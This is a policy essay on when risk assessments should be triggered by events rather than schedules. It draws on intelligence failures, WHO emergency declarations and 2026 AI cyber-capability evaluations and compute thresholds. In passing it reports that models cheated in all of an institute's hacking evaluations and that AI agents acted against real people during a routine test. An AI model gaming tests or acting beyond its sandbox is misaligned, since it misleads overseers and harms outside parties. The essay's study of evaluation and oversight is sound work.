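A shorter interval helps when new evidence arrives between editions and the analysts are willing to use it. Both conditions held in 1961, when satellite photographs let the agencies correct their missile gap estimate in September instead of the following summer. An update to *Global Trends* a year or two after publication could have covered ChatGPT. If the Pentagon had reported twice a year, it might have corrected its low forecast for China a few months sooner, although correcting a forecast for 2030 in 2021 still left plenty of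 time to respond.

More frequent editions would not have helped with the Soviet bomb, because the analysts had the calcium figures for more than two years and returned to the question several times. A trigger might not have helped either. If a rule had required a new assessment whenever a surprising shipment came to light, the same people would probably have judged the shipment against the same geological surveys. The forecasts of the 1960s support frequent repetition even less, because the agencies' errors grew even though they saw more silos every year.

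Those analysts lacked a reason to doubt their own premise. Each edition could begin by listing last year's forecasts beside the results, with growth scored separately from totals. *Assessing estimative accuracy* argues that this kind of scorekeeping is more practical than most people suppose. Each edition could also name the assumption behind its main forecast and the evidence that would overturn that assumption. In 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviets were short of uranium, and a hundredfold surplus of calcium should have been enough to make them reconsider. An assessor today who assumes that only an enormous training run can produce a dangerous AI model could make the same mistake.

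## Whether event-triggered assessments have come in time and been right

An event-triggered assessment is useful only if somebody notices the event, the assessment arrives before the decision it should inform, and its main judgement is right. Some have come quickly but been badly wrong, and others have been right but months late.

### Cuba, Iraq and North Korea

On 29 August 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed new Soviet anti-aircraft missile sites in Cuba. Soviet ships had been delivering arms all summer, and the US intelligence agencies responded with a special estimate outside their normal programme. They finished it on 19 September, three weeks after the flight, and judged that the Soviet Union could gain a considerable military advantage by putting nuclear missiles in Cuba but probably wouldn't, because it had never taken so large a risk. The first such missiles had reached the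 island earlier that month.

John McCone, the CIA's director, had guessed correctly. He argued that the anti-aircraft missiles made sense only if they protected something more valuable, and he cabled his doubts from France. But he had no direct evidence, and the analysts kept their judgement. Sherman Kent, whose office drafted the estimate, later argued that his staff had understood Soviet interests properly and that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had miscalculated. Khrushchev did have to withdraw the nuclear missiles, which supports Kent's argument, but policymakers also need to know when an adversary is about to act unwisely.

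New evidence corrected the mistake. Officials had kept U-2s away from western Cuba for more than five weeks, partly because they feared losing one. After agents reported that large missiles were being moved in the area, a U-2 photographed the launch sites on 14 October, 25 days after the estimate. If the agencies had repeated the estimate in early October, before that flight, they would probably have reached the same conclusion.

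The Iraq estimate of October 2002 was just as quick. In early September, senators expecting to vote on a war found that the intelligence agencies had no current National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, and the White House had not asked for one. The senators began requesting one on 9 September, and the agencies delivered it on 1 October. That was only just in time for the votes on 10 and 11 October, when both chambers authorised the use of force.

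American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991 and had not restarted the nuclear work. In 2005 a presidential commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

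The 22-day timetable left little time to question sources, but some of the worst errors predated the senators' request. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one defector, code-named Curveball. American analysts had been receiving his reports since 2000 and had accepted his story long before they had a deadline. Three more months would therefore have helped only if someone had used the time to check it.

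In 1998 a triggered assessment challenged a regular one on the same question. In their 1995 estimate of missile threats, US intelligence agencies had forecast that for the next 15 years no new country would develop or acquire a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states. Many Republicans in Congress, who wanted missile defences, distrusted the forecast. Congress set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary. After six months' work, it reported on 15 July that North Korea or Iran could threaten the United States within about five years of deciding to, perhaps with little or no warning. On 31 August North Korea fired a rocket over Japan. The agencies had expected a launch but not the rocket's third stage.

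The test made the commission seem right. In 1999 the agencies revised their forecast and said that the United States would most likely face a North Korean intercontinental missile by 2015, and probably an Iranian one. Later events fit the 1995 estimate better. By 2010, the end of its forecast period, no new country had successfully tested a missile that could reach the 48 contiguous states. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, and Iran had still not tested one by then.

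The commission's forecast is harder to check, because outsiders don't know when either government made its decision. The commission had asked what these countries could do, while the agencies in 1995 had asked what they would probably do. A general planning defences may reasonably care more about what they could do. But the launch in August didn't prove that the commission had forecast the dates better, though many people in Washington thought it did.

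### The World Health Organization's written trigger

The Iraq estimate began because a few senators asked for it, and the Rumsfeld Commission because enough members of Congress disliked an earlier answer. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, leaves less to initiative. Its International Health Regulations, revised in 2005 and binding on almost every country, contain probably the most developed written trigger for assessing any risk. When national officials learn of an outbreak or another worrying health event, they ask four questions:

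1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If officials answer yes to any two of the questions, their country must report the event to WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. For a few diseases, including smallpox and any new type of human flu, countries must report even a single case without going through the questions.

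WHO then makes a second assessment. Its director-general can convene a committee of outside experts to advise on whether the event is an international emergency, but the director-general decides. A declaration comes with temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless WHO renews them. The threshold is higher for a declaration than for a report, because the affected country can lose trade and visitors after a declaration.

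The four questions depend on words such as "serious" and "significant", which officials may understand differently. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested this in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011). They sent ten invented events to the responsible officials in 193 countries, and about three-quarters replied. For the five events that an expert panel thought countries should report, a median of 82% of the officials agreed with the panel. For the five it thought countries need not report, the median was only 51%, about what would be expected by chance.

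The officials were therefore fairly good at avoiding misses but poor at avoiding false alarms. For a trigger that leads only to a report, false alarms are better than misses, because WHO can discard a needless report. The test was easier than real life in one respect, because reporting an imaginary outbreak does not drive away tourists.

In two major epidemics, the longest delay came after WHO knew about the outbreak. WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. In June, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. Senior WHO officials discussed declaring an emergency that month, but they worried about antagonising the affected countries and damaging their economies. WHO's emergency committee first met in August, and WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days after announcing the outbreak. By then more than 900 people had died,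 and the final toll passed 11,000. An independent panel that reviewed WHO's response found the delay unjustifiable.

WHO declared an emergency faster for Covid-19. Its staff saw a public notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The expert committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split over whether the outbreak was an emergency. It met again on 30 January, when the director-general declared one. In 2021 an independent panel concluded that WHO could have made the declaration at the first meeting, eight days earlier. The panel was more critical of the response after the declaration. Many governments did little through February, a longer delay than WHO's.

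WHO has also been criticised for acting quickly. In April 2009 it declared an emergency over a new strain of flu one week after the United States reported its first cases. The pandemic proved milder than many had feared, and European politicians accused the organisation of exaggerating. That criticism may have made officials more hesitant over Ebola. The regulations give national officials 24 hours to report but set no deadline for the committee to meet or for the director-general to decide, and both delays occurred at those stages.

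### How Washington responded to Mythos

The US government had no written trigger for assessing dangerous AI models when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so officials had to design one while deciding what to do about the model. By 5 May, the White House's cyber office was working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The same day, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

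In late May the White House invited AI executives to watch President Trump sign an executive order, then cancelled the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by technology figures including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" on America's lead over China. He signed a very similar order on 2 June, 56 days after the Mythos announcement. The main difference was that developers could give the government up to 30 days' early access to a model, instead of up to 90 as in the draft.

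Mythos had been a major driver of these discussions, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). But the order only began the work of building a trigger, giving agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability, choose the threshold and agree on a voluntary framework with developers.

They met that deadline. On 3 August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that a White House official had confirmed the framework was finished but gave no details of its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The tests and thresholds are classified. The framework itself isn't, but the White House doesn't plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*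 (2026). By September, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit and the campaign group Protect Democracy was criticising the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). When Conner wrote on 13 October, outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered.

No public assessment is known to have resulted. The agencies may have written good classified ones, and the officials who protect government networks may have used them. But the new process came too late for Mythos, the model that prompted it. Agencies finished the framework almost four months after Mythos was announced, and selected partners already had the model by then.

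In the meantime, the government acted without a written trigger. In the second week of June, it imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and the publicly available Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, calls this a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that Anthropic's most advanced models were unavailable for 19 days, and that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before a wider launch.

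Accounts differ on the reason for the White House directive. Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter, said in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that officials feared users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, found that the private reports behind the decision described abilities that older models, including free ones, already had. These accounts could both be true. A safeguard may have failed, but if the model gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, the failure hardly changed the risk and the government acted on a false alarm.

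The official record is not enough to settle the question because the government published no assessment to justify the controls. An assessment would have had to compare Fable 5 with what attackers could already use, and that comparison might have taken a few days. Universities, hospitals and banks that relied on Anthropic's models learned without warning that a government decision could cut them off.

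### What the testing institutes published

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an assessment of Mythos much sooner. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* appeared by 20 April, within 13 days of the announcement, according to the institute's list of posts. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16.

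UK AISI said it could not tell from these results whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company, because the simulated network had no defenders and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. Mythos failed a second exercise, on a simulated industrial system, but the institute warned that this didn't prove the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office computers first.

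That caution was justified within about a month, when new tests showed that the April failure was not a limit on the technology. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the industrial exercise in three of ten attempts and the company network in six.

The institute had also predicted that other developers would probably build models with similar abilities. By 30 April it had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it comparable. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the hardest exercises, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026). Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected partners, but GPT-5.5 was already on general release, as the software developer Willison (2026) pointed out. A company that began improving its defences on the day of the Mythos announcement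 therefore had at most 23 days before anyone could use a similar model. Few companies can do much in that time, but an assessment published in May would have come after GPT-5.5's release.

The institute was less successful at predicting the pace. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months. UK AISI (2026) acknowledged that Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and that it didn't yet know whether the two models marked a faster trend or a single jump. Because it tested repeatedly, the institute found the error quickly, and it published the old estimates beside the new results.

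The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also publishes assessments. The new models assessed on its 2026 list are all Chinese, and American models appear mainly for comparison. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on 1 May. The developer's own figures suggested that the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months. It had chosen its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick ones that made the model look weak, and some were private, which made it harder for the developer to have trained the model for them. It also reproduced one of the developer's results to check that it was running the model properly.

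CAISI took longer to assess its next Chinese model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, with weights that anyone could download. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published a summary on 17 July, a month after the release. It concluded that the model's hacking skills resembled those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which implies a gap of about four months. UK AISI independently reached a similar estimate in a July post, putting GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

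The two bodies jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, after which nobody could recall them. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that deadline. Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps in the company network exercise, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In another test, on 41 known software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so about 20 times.

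This answer came quickly and was useful, since it suggested that the open release would not make the strongest hacking tools available to everyone. But nobody could have acted on a worrying result, because neither government controlled the release. The testers also had to rely on fewer exercises than usual because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, so they called the assessment preliminary and gave a wider margin of error.

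In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. CAISI's position has weakened since then. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new leader, Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Trump's order gave the centre no role (Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026). Days later, officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

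Politicians from both parties objected. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) urged the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible, and Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, demanded reasons for the reported block. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out after the pause reportedly began, so the pause either ended or never covered Chinese models. The government has since renamed the centre CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still gives it the job of leading unclassified evaluations.

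### Detection, speed and accuracy

The table shows the delay from the first public or official warning to the main assessment or declaration. The Rumsfeld Commission is not included because no single event triggered it.

| Case | Warning | Assessment or declaration | Days | Main judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in Cuba | 29 August 1962 | 19 September 1962 | 21 | Wrong |
| Iraqi weapons | 9 September 2002 | 1 October 2002 | 22 | Wrong |
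| Ebola | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | Right, but late |
| Covid-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | Right |
| Mythos Preview (UK) | 7 April 2026 | By 20 April 2026 | 13 at most | Supported by later tests |
| GLM-5.2 (US) | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 | Close to British result |
| Kimi K3 (UK and US) | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 | Preliminary |

Detection looks almost perfect in the table only because events that nobody noticed led to no assessment and so aren't listed. Ebola had been spreading for about three months before WHO announced it. For AI, a public release is the easiest event to detect, since the developer announces it. But a company can use a powerful model internally for months without outsiders knowing, and testing triggered by release doesn't cover those months.

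Analysts and testers usually finished their work within a month, even on difficult questions. The longest delays came when officials had to agree that an event was serious enough, as with Ebola, or had no procedure ready, as with the American response to Mythos. Governments can therefore save more time by settling in advance who decides, and by when, than by asking analysts to write faster.

Accuracy was tied more closely to the evidence available than to the timetable. The testers could run the AI models themselves, while the analysts in 1962 and 2002 had to infer the intentions and secret activities of hostile governments. The AI assessments also answered a narrower question. They measured what a model could do in a test, and a minister can learn little from that about who wants to use it for an attack or how well hospitals have protected their networks. The Cuba estimate would also look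 more accurate if the agencies had set out only to count anti-aircraft sites.

Even the narrower question can be hard to answer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave its partners. People who saw little difference from GPT-5.5 were right about the weaker version, but judging the risk required looking at the partners' version. In July, UK AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is, so testers have to review what the model did as well as count its successes.

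### Whether crises produce bad assessments

Critics of event-triggered assessment say that it rushes analysts at the moment when politicians most want a particular answer. Senators asked for the Iraq estimate, for example, because the president wanted authority for a war, and an analyst who doubted the prevailing view of Iraq's weapons had three weeks to challenge it. The Rumsfeld Commission had more time, but the members of Congress who wanted it had already decided that the earlier estimate understated the threat.

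Pressure can cause delay as well as exaggeration. In 2014, WHO officials leaned towards waiting because they worried about the economic harm of a declaration. In May 2026, technology executives persuaded the White House to postpone an order they thought too restrictive. Politics can affect a regular report too, as the changing contents of the Annual Threat Assessment suggest, but at least its date isn't chosen to suit a crisis.

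Rushing can make AI tests less accurate. Models usually do better on a task with more computing power. Mythos was still improving when it reached UK AISI's computing limit, so its scores were probably too low. A hurried tester who sets a smaller limit will underestimate a model by more. Running fewer tests also widens the margin of error, as with Kimi K3.

Triggered assessments can be both fast and careful if the preparation is already done. UK AISI had been building harder tests since 2023, and could run Mythos through the same exercises as earlier models. The American agencies began developing their classified tests after Mythos appeared. A government that wants fast triggered assessments must therefore pay permanent staff to test models even when there is no crisis. It also needs secure equipment. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations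 during a routine evaluation, and it has since tightened its safeguards.

A scheduled assessment can be wrong even when it isn't rushed, as the American estimates of the Soviet bomb were. Using time carefully matters more than having more of it. For the Iraq estimate, one person with the authority to ask where the story about mobile laboratories came from might have helped more than an extra month.

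### Why raw error rates mislead

Supporters of triggers also reply that triggered assessments follow surprising events and so deal with harder questions than regular ones do, which should make their error rates higher even if the analysts are equally good.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the same analysts are right on 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. A yearly report covers 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, while a year's triggered assessments cover 20 easy and 80 hard:

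yearly report = 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

triggered assessments = 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%

The triggered assessments look far worse than the scheduled ones, although the same people wrote both and were no less skilled when a trigger fired. The 94% success rate of the Canadian analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied therefore can't be compared directly with the failures over Cuba and Iraq. Expecting things to stay as they are often works on routine questions, but it produced the mistake over Cuba because the Soviet Union was doing something it had not done before.

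The comparison is also skewed toward famous cases. People remember the Iraq estimate because a war followed. An urgent assessment that correctly finds an alarming report is no cause for concern may stay classified, where historians won't count it. The few famous cases aren't a random sample, so nobody could calculate a trustworthy error rate from them.

Supporters could use this reply to excuse any failure by calling the question hard after the answer proved wrong. It also doesn't help the minister who received the bad assessment. If analysts are right only 60% of the time on the questions that trigger assessments, they should say so, and the minister should ask for more evidence before doing anything irreversible. The Iraq estimate's main fault was its high confidence in weakly supported claims.

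A fairer method compares each set of forecasts with a simple rule applied to the same questions, such as assuming that nothing will change. Researchers can do this with the Brier score, the average squared error of a set of probabilities:

skill = 1 − (analysts' score / simple rule's score)

Suppose the simple rule scores 0.05 on easy questions and 0.25 on hard ones, while the analysts score 0.04 and 0.20. The analysts' raw error is five times greater on the hard questions, but their skill is 0.2 on both sets because their error is 20% lower than the rule's each time. A better test would have the regular team and the triggered team answer the same question separately. The estimates of 1995 and 1998 came close to this, but they covered slightly different questions, and which was better depends on whether the reader wanted a likely date or a warning of what was possible.

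Nobody can calculate skill without a complete record, including the triggers that fired for no good reason and the assessments that found nothing. The British institute's public posts begin such a record by naming the model, the tests and the result. The American framework gives outsiders nothing comparable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It recommends that independent, federally funded research centres with secure facilities check the assessments. De Mooy proposes a cheaper first step, publishing yearly figures for how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. Those figures would let Congress see whether the reviews finish before the models come out, without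 revealing any secret tests.

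## AI triggers based on computing power and measured capability

Most written triggers for AI are based on either the computing power used to train a model or what the finished model can do. European and Californian lawmakers chose computing power, which a developer can calculate before the model exists. The White House chose capability, which is more directly related to the danger but can be tested only on a finished or nearly finished model.

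### What a compute threshold counts

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and a compute threshold counts them. Engineers usually estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 10^26 operations.

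A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware. Suppose it has 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and it uses 40% of that capacity. The chips then do 8 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in about 145 days. The company has to reserve the chips well in advance, so it knows before training starts whether the model will cross the threshold. An inspector can check the figure afterwards against records of chip use.

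The EU's AI Act uses this early knowledge. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The training run in the example would pass 10^25 operations after about 15 days, but the duty to notify would begin sooner, when the company learned that the run would cross the threshold. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can amend the threshold as the technology changes.

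American lawmakers set the threshold ten times higher. Under SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills on advanced AI had failed, while modest ones that copied what companies already did had become law.

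The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would apply the same 10^26 threshold nationally. Its count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes). Otherwise, a developer could stop the original training just below the threshold and add the rest later. But the definition doesn't mention the computing a model uses to answer questions, although more of it usually improves results on hard tasks. It also doesn't mention the computing behind a stronger model whose answers a developer uses as training material.

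The FRONTIER Act would use a compute threshold to determine which models are covered, and a developer's spending and revenue to determine its obligations. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report when releasing it. A developer that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would need a safety framework, a yearly audit and, normally, a summary every three months of the risks from using its models internally. With $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, it would have to hire a licensed outside assessor, who would report at least every six months. The bill therefore uses a trigger to select companies and a schedule to keep checking them. However, a company that spent $10 billion on models all below 10^26 operations would face none of these requirements.

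Anthropic (2026) published a rival proposal in June. It would cover developers of models above 10^25 operations if they also have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on research.

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it starts | How the threshold can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, testing and risk reduction | The Commission can amend it |
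| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | A public report at release, and more for large companies | The legislature can amend it |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | 10^26 | A public report at release, and more for large companies | An official can only raise it |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25, plus a revenue or spending test | Testing, public reports and outside evaluation | An agency reviews the criteria yearly |

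### How quickly the number loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a certain level of capability takes 10^26 operations today, the amount needed t years from now is:

operations = 10^26 / 6^t

After one year the same capability takes about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, and after two years about 2.8 × 10^24. The requirement drops below 10^25 after about 15 months, so lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would restore the original coverage for only about that long. California's threshold is 14 months old, so at this rate a developer could now use about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to match a model that barely crossed it in September 2025.

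The sixfold figure is an average, and efficiency may improve faster for some skills than for others. But Anthropic has since published direct evidence of the problem. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes training after the original run. The broader count in the FRONTIER Act would therefore still exclude these models. A reply to that post noted that the largest models, such as Mythos, may have used more, since Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of them.

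Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that a rule based only on 10^26 operations could miss capable models and had already failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that a threshold of 10^25 would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently than its rivals do. Anthropic deserves some credit for arguing for a rule that would bind it more tightly, but outsiders can't check the comparison because the other developers keep their figures secret.

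Secrecy also weakens compute thresholds. A developer can easily calculate how much compute it used to train a model, but outsiders can't do so easily. Anthropic says that public estimates of its training compute were too high. A regulator that relied on them would have thought the 10^26 threshold covered more Claude models than it did. A duty to notify, like the EU's, solves this only if somebody can inspect the records of a company that doesn't report.

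### Whether the threshold should rise or fall

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary of commerce "increase" the compute threshold by regulation, along with the revenue and spending thresholds, but only Congress could lower the compute threshold. At least every two years, the under secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

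The bill doesn't explain this choice, but its sponsors have said they want narrow coverage. Obernolte said the bill focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models", and his co-sponsor Scott Franklin spoke of a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office calls the official's rule-making power "narrow". A power only to raise the threshold suits that aim, because an appointed official could use it to release companies from duties but never to impose duties on new ones.

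David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, has argued against a low threshold. In October he warned that a bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). By his figures, leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold. He argued that compliance costs would fall on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

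Training costs partly support his argument. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each chip, running the 20,000 chips in the earlier example would cost about $140 million to reach 10^26 operations but only $14 million to reach 10^25. Many start-ups can raise $14 million, and more will be able to train such models as chips improve. But the revenue and spending test in Anthropic's June proposal would exempt most of them, so his objection is strongest against a law that uses computing power alone.

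This dispute depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models of the day should rise as the largest training runs grow, or it will soon cover ordinary products. But if the aim is to catch any model that could help someone attack a power station, the threshold should fall as efficiency improves, because smaller models will be able to give the same help. Defences also matter, because once companies have fixed the flaws that a model like Mythos can find, another model with the same skill is less dangerous. But repairing software takes time, and preparing for a biological attack takes much longer.

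The FRONTIER Act mixes the two aims. It directs the under secretary to set a threshold that covers models presenting catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper hardware may be a reason to raise the threshold, since it lets more companies train large but unremarkable models. Better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower it. An official who found that models trained with 10^25 operations had become dangerous could publish that finding but could not act on it. At sixfold a year, efficiency would improve 36-fold between two-yearly reviews.

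Congress could let the official raise or lower the threshold but require more notice before lowering it, which would still protect small companies from sudden new duties. Anthropic's proposal is closer to this because it would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year. The company also suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense, as the computing power needed to train a dangerous model falls.

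### How the American capability threshold works

Trump's June 2026 order already uses a capability threshold for cyber operations, which the director of the NSA sets. Under the text in the Federal Register, agencies must develop and maintain a classified process for testing models. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can work with officials to choose which trusted partners get the model after the government's early access period of up to 30 days.

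This design measures a dangerous skill directly, which avoids the main fault of a compute threshold. It also allows questions about an unfinished model, which gives some of the early warning that a capability test alone would not provide.

But the order covers only cyber skills. A model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon would not qualify unless it also had strong cyber skills. Anthropic's proposal would require tests in four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The order also sets no date for reconsidering the threshold. Agencies have to "maintain" the tests, which may lead them to update the tests and the threshold, but nobody has to report any updates.

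Developers' own safety frameworks cover more kinds of harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without safeguards. To test whether a model could help with biological weapons, a developer can have novices simulate the central steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates. Such trials are slow and expensive, so a government would struggle to repeat them for every new release.

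Cost is a good reason to keep a compute threshold as well. Officials could use computing power to decide which models to test and the test results to decide what to do about them. They could then set the compute threshold low, because crossing it would lead only to a test. The rules would still need to require developers to report any small model that did unexpectedly well in their own tests.

The Federation of American Scientists wants research centres to check the government's assessments and names four candidates, including the MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers and already have the technical staff. The agencies would still make the final decision.

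The centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government, since they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could still catch a technical mistake, such as a test that a model failed only because the testers set it up badly. The Federation accepts that another assessor would add time and expense. With at most 30 days of access, the centres would need to work alongside the NSA instead of waiting for it to finish.

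The Federation's other proposal concerns the trusted partners who get a model early. These might be hospitals, banks or electricity companies that want to repair their systems before attackers can use the same model. The order contains no criteria for choosing them. The Federation wants NIST, the government's standards institute, to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency. This would let a small electricity company find out whether it could apply and make favouritism easier to spot, but it would not make the trigger more accurate.

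### Triggers based on change since the last test

Once every new model passes a fixed threshold, officials can no longer use the threshold to decide which models need a new assessment. They can instead assess a model when it differs enough from the last one they assessed.

In their 2024 safety policies, AI developers used *effective compute* to decide when to assess their models. This is the number of training operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference model, so it rises when a company finds a better method, even if it buys no more chips. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model fully assessed, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute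 and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches a multiple of m after this long:

years = ln m / ln g

Suppose efficiency improves sixfold a year and training runs stay the same size. A fourfold trigger then fires after about nine months, and a sixfold trigger after a year. If the number of operations also triples every year, the combined annual growth factor, g, is 18, and the waits fall to about six and seven months. DeepMind's three-month rule would have come first in both cases. Anthropic's six-month rule would have come first in the slower case and at about the same time as its compute trigger in the faster one. In practice, these policies therefore worked mainly as fixed schedules, with the compute triggers as a safeguard against sudden jumps.

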